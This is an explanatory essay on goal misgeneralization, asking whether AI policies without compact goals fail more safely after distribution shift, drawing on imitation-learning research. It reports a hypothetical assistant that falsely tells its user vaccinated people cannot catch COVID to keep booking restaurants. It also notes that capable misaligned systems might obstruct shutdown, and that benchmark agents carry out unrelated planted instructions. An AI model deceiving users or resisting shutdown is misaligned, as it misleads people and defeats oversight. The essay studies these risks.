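# Do AI Policies Without Goals Fail More Safely in Unfamiliar Conditions?

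## Two ways a trained policy can fail in new conditions

An AI system that works well in training can fail in two ways when conditions change. It may stop doing anything useful, or it may carry on skilfully towards an outcome its designers never intended. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, generally consider the skilful failure more dangerous. A common assumption is that only a system with a goal can fail skilfully, and that a system running on learned habits would just stop doing anything useful. If that is right, AI without goals is safer in unfamiliar conditions.

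### Policies, training and distribution shift

A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. A chess program takes in a board position and makes a move, and a chatbot takes in the conversation so far and produces the next stretch of text. In most modern systems, a neural network implements the policy, and nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters to raise its score on a set of training situations. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe this as a search through possible parameter settings. The score depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks that act alike in every training situation get the same score, however differently they would act elsewhere.

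A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets later. Researchers call the new situations off-distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a developer trains an assistant to arrange Alice's social life. Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants, so the assistant books tables. When the pandemic arrives, Alice would rather meet by video call.

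Throughout training, "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice would like it" called for the same action, so the data favoured neither. They call for different actions only in the new conditions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal-environment ambiguity as the case where two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it. More data helps, but some features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries.

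In the pandemic, the assistant might write to restaurants that have closed, mix up the replies and leave Alice with an unusable calendar. That would be a capability failure, in which the policy stops doing anything effective after the shift. Or the assistant might handle the correspondence perfectly but keep booking tables. In a dialogue Shah and colleagues invented, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual place. When she worries about getting sick, it tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the policy stays effective but acts as if it pursued an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues ascribe a goal to a policy when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the network represents that goal internally.

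### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, made a similar distinction in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a novel situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. Like a security hole, such a failure creates an opportunity for harm but does not consistently work against human values. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. This does consistently work against human values, and Christiano held that it poses an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology or situation.

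"Benign" is a slightly unfortunate word for the milder kind of failure. Christiano conceded that incompetent AI, like incompetent people, could be an existential risk where the stakes are high enough, but thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate such failures in the worst case. The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, gets it slightly wrong, and then searches all available strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. The search turns a small error of competence into a powerful push in the wrong direction.

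Incompetence had real consequences in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation blacked out roughly 30% of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a human operator to confirm. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the replies. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts over 1,500 cars that stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

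The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages but failed at this scale. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode a warning shot: "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." Waymo has since updated the fleet, but it continues to encounter other unusual conditions. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company issued another recall in November 2026, this time over closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control.

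Under Christiano's classification, the blackout was a benign failure, because none of the cars had an objective that delaying an ambulance would serve. The example is imperfect, since engineers designed the confirmation step and people were part of the bottleneck. Still, the errors were correlated. Many cars with the same procedures met the same unusual conditions at the same time and stopped in much the same way.

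### Capability and alignment as separate axes

*2-D Robustness* (Vladimir Mikulik, 2019) measures robustness on two axes, whereas engineers usually treat it as one number, the drop in performance when a system leaves its training distribution. The first axis is how well the system's capabilities survive the change, and the second is alignment, meaning how well its objective still matches the intended one. A system whose capabilities collapse simply breaks, which corresponds to Christiano's benign failure. A system that stays capable while its objective no longer matches the intended one fails in the malign way. Mikulik thought malign failure was generally more dangerous, because a sufficiently capable system might obstruct attempts to shut it down.

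Robust capability is good only to the extent that robust alignment accompanies it, so more robustness is not always better. For some systems, Mikulik wrote, people may prefer total confusion in new situations to competence in pursuit of the wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the same distinction to warn that the usual methods for improving generalization may do nothing about goal misgeneralization, or make it worse. For example, if Alice's assistant understands her better, it will be better at persuading her to go to the restaurant.

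Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent failed in both ways. The agent moved through a simulated 3D landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training it often had a partner that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included past rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the competent agent did worse than an incompetent one would have. That ranking depends on the penalty for wrong spheres. If the game had only rewarded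 correct ones, following the wrong partner would have been little worse than standing still.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the distinction into a formal test. Take a record $\tau$ of what a policy did in the new environment, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the policy is an "agent" that acts to maximize some reward function. On the other it is a "device", a policy that runs without optimizing for anything. Each explanation gives the record a probability, averaged over the candidate reward functions in the one case and over the candidate devices in the other. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the policy earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

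$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

A policy's behavioural objective is the reward function it appears to optimize. Langosco and colleagues say the distinction matters for safety because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas capability failures carry only the risk of "accidents due to incompetence". Those accidents can still be serious, as the experience of firefighters in San Francisco suggests.

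It is unclear how separate the axes are, and Mikulik admitted that they had no obvious measures. One reader of *2-D Robustness* asked for an example of a capability failure that nobody could redescribe as the pursuit of some other objective. Another suggested a robot that plans by search and performs badly in a new setting because the planning problem is too hard for its algorithm. The same commenter granted that even then, one could work backwards from the robot's clumsy path to a strange reward function that the path maximizes. The reply was that observers can usually examine more than the path. They can retrain the system slightly, or prompt it differently, and see whether the missing competence appears.

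Others doubt that the distinction between capability failures and goal failures is sharp enough to be useful. A reviewer commenting on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, in which Hubinger defined separate terms for robust capabilities and robust objectives, expected performance to rise smoothly with computing power, data and model size, with no clear divide between the two. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with capability failure, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that visibly fails. This is a reason to expect fewer malign failures in use than the games suggest, at least where the capability failure shows up before deployment.

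*No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether AI agents working through a computer's command line used relevant cues in their surroundings while ignoring unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a standard test of capability, but scored only 23% on this measure of task alignment. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as capable, at 70%, and scored 72% on task alignment. GPT-5.5 was the best of all the models at using cues, but it lost points because it often finished the task and carried out the unrelated instructions as well.

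*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) found that differences in capability between models explained 43% of the variation in alignment on one set of tasks and 50% on another. A component independent of capability explained 39% on both, although on one set the evidence for it fell just short of statistical significance. Capability and alignment are therefore partly separable, but capability still accounts for much of what looks like alignment. Neither result shows what happens to a model's objective after a distribution shift, which was Mikulik's concern.

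### Why internal search came into it

Mikulik's note grew out of the work with Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below", since this optimizer sits one level below the training algorithm.) The definition depends on how the system works internally, not on its effects. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for anything. Developers choose the score used in training but not the mesa-optimizer's own objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training. Off-distribution, this objective guides the system's actions, rather than the training score.

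Hubinger and colleagues noted that developers might be able to avoid malign failures by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising, for instance by training systems only on narrow tasks. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. Barnett questioned whether a system without internal search would be safer in *Malign generalization without internal search*, arguing that an agent that only matches each situation to a stored sequence of actions could also competently do the wrong thing. Hubinger replied that simple examples of this were easy to accept, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seemed to need optimization. Hubinger remained "pretty uncertain" about it.

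### Three claims

The case for thinking that policies without goals fail more safely comes down to three claims.

The first way a policy can fail is by losing competence in new conditions, and Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect this of policies without goals. A policy has no goal, in the sense used here, when a list of its rules predicts its behaviour at least as well as any short description of an outcome. A system that searches can work out the best action for the case in front of it, while training has to prepare learned rules in advance and spread its tuning across every kind of situation that might come up. But "follow the partner" is a simple rule, and the policy still followed competently after the switch to a bad partner.

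The second claim is that losing competence limits the harm a system can do, because a system that cannot act effectively cannot outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. How reassuring this is depends on where the system is deployed. A self-driving car that stops moving, for example, can still block a fire engine.

The third claim is that systematic harm, meaning harm from errors that point the same way each time, requires a goal. This follows from the other two claims, that policies without goals always become incoherent and that incoherent policies do only limited, scattered damage. But if observers ascribe goals from behaviour alone, they can find a goal to match any systematic harm, and the claim could never turn out false. Testing it requires a way to tell whether a policy has a goal without inferring that goal from the harm.

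## What it means for a policy to have no compact goal

An observer can test whether a policy has a goal in at least three ways: by looking inside it, by trying to predict what it will do, or by comparing the lengths of two descriptions of it. The results often agree, but they differ for some policies that behave competently.

### Three tests for a goal

The structural test uses Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, so a policy passes only if it searches internally with an objective of its own. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" way to define optimization. By this standard, plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, while human brains also run goal-directed search.

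In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Barnett doubted that even humans count as optimizers under a definition that requires explicit search. Heuristics do most of the selection, usually leaving people at most three or four alternatives to weigh before they act. A reader replied that people do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when they are trying to get out of debt. Barnett also described a small neural network that plays a maze game by heading for a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall. An observer would probably assume that it was comparing ways to collect more keys, but it only maps the current state of the board to the next move.

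The interpretive test can be applied without examining a system's internals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, Dennett counts the system as really having those beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, can assume that it wants to win and so narrow its many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen. Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 Dennett was stressing that although observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, how well it works is an objective fact.

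The description-length test compares two descriptions of a policy. One is a list of rules that link observations to actions. The other is an outcome plus a planner, a procedure that turns a goal into actions. The policy has a goal if the second description is shorter. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with examples from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "heat when the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as the goal "keep the room close to the setting".

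Their last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without its usual tree search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. The network therefore passes the description-length test even though it is purely reactive, but it would fail the structural test.

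A compact goal is a short description that predicts behaviour better than a list of rules. This is the earlier definition of a goal, and it follows the description-length test. The test can apply to networks whose internal workings nobody understands, and it leaves open whether a system needs internal search to do systematic harm.

### Why the goal has to be compact

Any system can be said to have a goal if the goal need not be compact. Hubinger and colleagues show this by defining a reward that is 1 whenever the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Under that definition, a bottle cap has the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. Dennett made the same point about the lectern in a lecture room. We could suppose that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, which would explain why it keeps still. But everyone already knew that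 the lectern would keep still, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit that behaviour.

An observer who infers a policy's goal from the systematic harm it causes hasn't predicted anything new. To make a new prediction, the observer would have to infer the goal from the policy's behavior in some situations and then use it to predict the harm in others.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved something more general. They define a planner $p$ as any function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. A planner may be as biased or irrational as one likes. Their first theorem is that

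$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ and every } R \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi.$$

To prove this, let the planner $p$ return the policy $\pi$ for every reward function. So even someone who knows exactly what a system would do in every situation cannot deduce its reward function without assuming something about how it plans.

The assistant kept booking restaurants for Alice during the pandemic, and two explanations fit every booking it made. It may have had the wrong goal and planned well for it, or it may have had the right goal and planned badly because it wrongly treated restaurants as the best way for Alice to see her friends.

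An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They show that three useless accounts are about as simple as any account can be:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$, paired with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
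- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward.

This is because any planner and reward that together produce $\pi$ contain enough information to reconstruct $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Turning $\pi$ into one of the useless pairs takes very little extra code. Simplicity also doesn't settle the direction of a goal, because if a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, the reversed planner and the negated reward fit it too and are about as simple. On this measure, a person who wants something and is good at getting it looks the same as a person who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.

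The three useless accounts do not undermine the idea of a compact goal, because each stores the entire policy inside the planner or the reward and so is no shorter than the policy. But the argument is a problem for the description-length test in its ideal form. A goal plus a planner is a program that produces the policy. If a "list of rules" can be any program, it can include a planner too, and the goal description will never be much shorter. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, among other things, a measure of simplicity that also counts computation time. In their experiments, they restrict rules to simple reactions.

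An observer has to decide in advance what kind of planner to assume and what counts as a rule. The natural choices are a reasonably competent planner and, for the rules, a plain list of cues and actions. Whether a policy has a compact goal always depends on these choices, so two observers who choose differently may disagree about it even if both are right about the behaviour.

### Agents and devices in a gridworld

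Langosco and colleagues made these choices explicit when they tested their definition of goal misgeneralization in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the system can move up, down, left or right. In this grid, the agent and device explanations of a path $\tau$ take a simple form.

An agent wants to reach a particular square. Each accessible square is a possible goal, with a reward function $R$ that pays 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere, and all of them start out equally likely. The agent takes a best step towards its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and errs with probability $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows how error-prone it is, so the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$:

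$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the probability of each goal before anyone has seen the path. A device $d$ is a table that assigns a move to each kind of cell it might be facing: empty, wall, start or goal. The calculation averages over all such tables, again with errors:

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d) \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid d)\, d\varepsilon.$$

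If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues applied this to four kinds of path. Lower numbers in the table's middle columns mean that the explanation predicts the path better.

| Kind of path | How the system moves | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of agent |
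|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest route to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal has moved, but the system takes the shortest route to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps from an unfamiliar start, unless it happens on the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | The goal has moved, and the system takes the shortest route to the new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

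For the capability failure, the calculation is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{e^{-72}}{e^{-72} + e^{-69}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.047.$$

The published figure is slightly higher, at 0.0674, and rounding 72 and 69 is enough to explain the gap. For the path to the old goal square, the difference is 15.9 in the other direction, so the agent explanation is about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation.

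The method separates competent travel to the wrong place from helpless wandering, but none of the four paths comes from a competent system that follows rules. A system that picks one of four moves at random for 50 steps has a probability of $4^{-50}$ of taking any particular path, which is a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4$, or about 69.3. The device explanation scored 69, so its rules predicted the path roughly as well as random guessing. It beat the agent explanation only because the agent explanation did slightly worse than chance.

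### Different mechanisms behind the same path

Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by formula and did not train any networks for this test. That is legitimate because the method takes only the path as input, but for the same reason the method cannot distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same path. For example, a network that never plans could store one move for each cell, and together these moves could lead to the top right corner by the shortest route. This network would score as an agent, just like a planner heading for that corner. The devices could not imitate it, because their rules depend on the cell ahead and not on their position in the grid.

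Whether this counts as an error depends on the test. The network has no internal search, so it fails the structural test. But it does have a compact goal on the original grid, because "go to the top right corner" describes its behaviour there in far fewer words than a list of several hundred moves. If someone put a new wall across the stored route, a planner would find a way round, while this network would keep moving into it.

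A similar problem affects the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Dennett's idea. The measure is how much better an observer predicts a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

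MacDermott and colleagues exclude a policy's own actions from the outcomes it might be pursuing. Otherwise every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, because doing what it does would count as its goal. But their measure covers only the situations in which the observer watches the policy, and a goal may predict behaviour well there just because it correlates with the true one. They suggest that true goals would still predict behaviour after a distribution shift, but leave testing this to future work.

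Looking inside the system can help. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to cross a grid to reach a target. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and examined its internal representations. These contained a coarse map showing roughly where the agent and the target were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned, the representations shifted from spatial cues towards the choice of the next action. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests are not enough to characterize how agents pursue objectives. An internal map that includes the target is a kind of evidence that the agent's moves alone cannot provide, although a system could have such a map without searching over it.

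### Random policies, single rules and changing goals

A heuristic policy consists of many heuristics and has no compact goal. It is easy to confuse with a random policy because both can get a low probability of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid containing coloured balloons and scored how well its paths fit a device and an agent, with lower scores meaning a better fit. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, it scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, compared with 138.6 for pure guessing. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, it scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, compared with 34.7 for guessing.

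Neither path looks like the pursuit of a goal, but only the circling can be predicted from rules. The comparison with guessing therefore matters as much as the one between agent and device. It also matters for safety, because a policy that follows rules can repeat the same mistake every time the same cue appears.

Running in circles takes only one simple rule, however, and a heuristic policy has many. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path far better than the explanation that it was an agent trying to avoid them, with a score of 20.1 against 45.6 (lower is better). "Move right" is harder to classify because, like the thermostat's rule, it is about as short as the corresponding goal, "get as far right as possible". The rule and the goal predict different behaviour only where the policy must first go left to get around an obstacle.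 If it gets stuck there, it was following the rule, and if it goes round, the goal describes it better. The same question arises with trained game agents, such as the one in CoinRun that ran past a coin to the right-hand end of the level. Whichever description is better, one short sentence covers the behaviour, so a policy like this is not a heuristic policy in the sense used here.

Some policies have several goals and switch between them depending on the context. In another of the experiments, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed a single goal for the whole path, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation's 64.5 (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent explanation scored 30.3, much better than the device explanation. The result changed because they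 permitted different descriptions of the same path.

This method adds a penalty each time the goal changes, which grows with the logarithm of the number of steps so far and the logarithm of the number of candidates. An assistant that always books restaurants for friends and video calls for colleagues would need only two goals and a rule for choosing between them, which is still compact. A policy that needed a new goal at every turn would have a description as long as its list of rules. In the extreme case, with one goal per situation, the description becomes Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the policy does. There is no sharp line between policies with a compact set of goals and policies without one.

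### Arithmetic from a bag of heuristics

Policies that circle or follow walls are not very capable. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that some older language models used what they call a bag of heuristics for a harder task, basic arithmetic. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately, with no written working.

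To find which parts of a network mattered, the researchers ran it on one problem while replacing a single component's activity with that component's activity on another problem. If the answer changed, the component was important. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified together accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. In the middle and later layers, around 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for each of the four operations.

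Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others follow rules that apply when the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rule types like these. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68. Each rule makes certain numbers slightly more likely, and 158 becomes the most likely answer because many unrelated rules support it.

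Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the rules cause the answers. They switched off all the neurons for one type of rule and measured accuracy on problems to which the rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from an average of 95%, and the drop was larger than on other problems. A complete collapse would have been surprising, because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from irrelevant rules. The researchers also examined Pythia at different stages of training. The rules had built up gradually, and the model's accuracy depended on them even at the earliest stage tested, when it was already fairly good at arithmetic.

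The researchers defined the rule types themselves, so their categories may suit humans better than networks. They also point out that these models treat a number such as 226 as a single unit. Models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently, since the arithmetic methods children learn at school depend on separate digits.

A goal of giving the correct answer would be compact and would predict most of what these models do. But it would describe only the text that the model itself produces, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goals against its own output tells an observer very little. It also would not predict which problems the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues first suspected that the model failed on problems for which it had too few rules. However, the problems that the smaller Llama model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average,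 than those it got right, though these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

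## The argument that policies without goals do less harm when they fail

At its strongest, the argument is that policies without goals do less harm when they fail than policies with wrong goals, so its defenders can admit that policies without goals do some harm.

1. After a distribution shift, a heuristic policy loses competence, because it relies on cues that no longer go along with success. A policy that plans towards a goal can work out a new route, so it stays competent.
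2. A policy that has lost competence can do only limited harm. A competent policy with a wrong goal can steer the world into arbitrarily bad states.
3. Therefore, serious systematic harm after a distribution shift comes from policies with goals, and a heuristic policy is safer whenever there is a real chance that training has produced a wrong goal.

A planner with the right goal would presumably do better than a policy that has stopped working, so a lot depends on how likely a wrong goal is. Let $q$ be that probability, $H_w$ the harm a planner does with a wrong goal, and $H_i$ the harm an incompetent policy does. If a planner with the right goal does no harm, the heuristic policy is safer when

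$$q\,H_w > H_i.$$

If $q$ is 1%, a wrong goal has to be more than 100 times as harmful as incompetence. Nobody knows these numbers, but the inequality shows how strongly the argument depends on the second premise. If there is no limit to the harm a wrong goal can do, even a tiny $q$ is enough.

### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The best-studied support for the first premise comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each moment of the expert's demonstrations as a separate example and trains the policy to choose the expert's action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can go wrong because a policy's actions affect which situations it meets next. A single mistake can therefore cause a distribution shift by taking the policy into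 situations the expert never encountered.

Suppose that in the situations the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The chance that the policy has left the expert's path by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. Once it has left, its training no longer guarantees anything about its behavior, and it may incur the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up $t\varepsilon$ over all $T$ steps gives roughly $T^2\varepsilon/2$, which is within the bound.

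With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If each mistake added one unit of loss and had no further consequences, the expected total loss would be $T\varepsilon = 0.1$, a hundredth of the bound. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake would lose about 4.9 of the 100 steps on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth really does occur in some problems. In one example, a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction to go on. Its expected number of mistakes is

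$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which comes to about 4.7 for the same values of $\varepsilon$ and $T$. Someone who had tested the system only with correct previous items would have expected 0.1.

The bound supports the first premise less than it appears to. It describes the worst case, and it applies to any policy that matches the expert this closely, whether the policy follows rules or plans, since the proof doesn't depend on how the policy works internally. The theorem also can't support the second premise, because it assumes that no step costs more than 1.

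Ross and colleagues also found a way to reduce the compounding. Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each of them. It adds the answers to the training data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If a policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound becomes

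$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is. With $u = 5$, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. Where mistakes are irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that in the worst case, even an expert who answers questions can't help the learner do better than behaviour cloning.

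DAgger adds examples of how to recover, from which the policy can learn further rules, but it doesn't give the policy a goal. A heuristic policy may therefore stay competent after a mistake if its training included similar mistakes, so how quickly it breaks down depends on the training data as well as on the lack of a goal.

### When acting is worse than doing nothing

The original analysis suits problems with separate choices, such as moves in a board game. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems such as robots, where actions vary continuously. It notes that with separate choices, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, and a suitable training loss can sometimes remove the growth altogether. With continuous actions, it proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that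 grow exponentially, even if the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances would die away on their own.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable. The demonstrations aren't enough to tell which system the learner is in, and each expert's behaviour would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but a poor imitation of either expert. Any policy that imitates well therefore risks destabilizing the system it is in.

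Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system built to be difficult in this way. No control and random control both produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. A learned policy that fails can therefore do more damage than random control or none, if it keeps acting on a system that would have been fine on its own. This is a problem for the second premise, although the simulation was a deliberately hard case. They also found that more varied demonstrations or more complex policies can avoid the exponential growth in errors.

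One such technique is action chunking, in which a robot carries out a short sequence of actions before observing its surroundings again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that accuracy on demonstrations isn't enough because it only guarantees that the policy matches the expert close to the expert's path. A few large errors can make the system unstable, no matter how accurate the policy would have been on the expert's path afterwards.

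A robot can do better by looking less often. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that choosing each action from an old observation worked at least as well as chunking. This is partly because such a policy reacts less to its own recent mistakes, and partly because the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier.

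Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured what happens to a mistake once a robot has made it. Goyal nudged one action by about as much as the policy typically errs, in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, and tracked the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed paths. If $\Delta_j$ is that distance after $j$ steps, then roughly

$$\log \lVert \Delta_j \rVert \approx \alpha + \lambda j,$$

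where $\alpha$ reflects the size of the nudge. The error grows if $\lambda$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was common and clear shrinkage was rare. Letting the policy choose fresh actions after the nudge seldom turned growth into shrinkage. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly, since copying an expert does not reliably produce it.

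But the growth was often modest. In human demonstrations, the median $\lambda$ was 0.009 on one task and 0.017 on another. At a constant rate, an error would grow by about 24% on the first task and 50% on the second over the 24 steps measured. This is much slower than the growth in the worst-case theorems, so a robot might well finish a short task before the error mattered.

None of this work compares heuristic policies with planners. Goyal's robots did "replan", but only in the sense that the learned policy produced new actions from the new situation. A planner has to predict outcomes to compare them, and if it also learned to do this in training, its predictions may fail in new conditions. The first premise's claim about planners therefore rests mostly on the general reasoning of Hubinger and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues add that competence survives a shift only if training was diverse,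 a condition that concerns training more than planning. Without enough variety in the training environment, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions that fail elsewhere.

### Falling back on a constant answer

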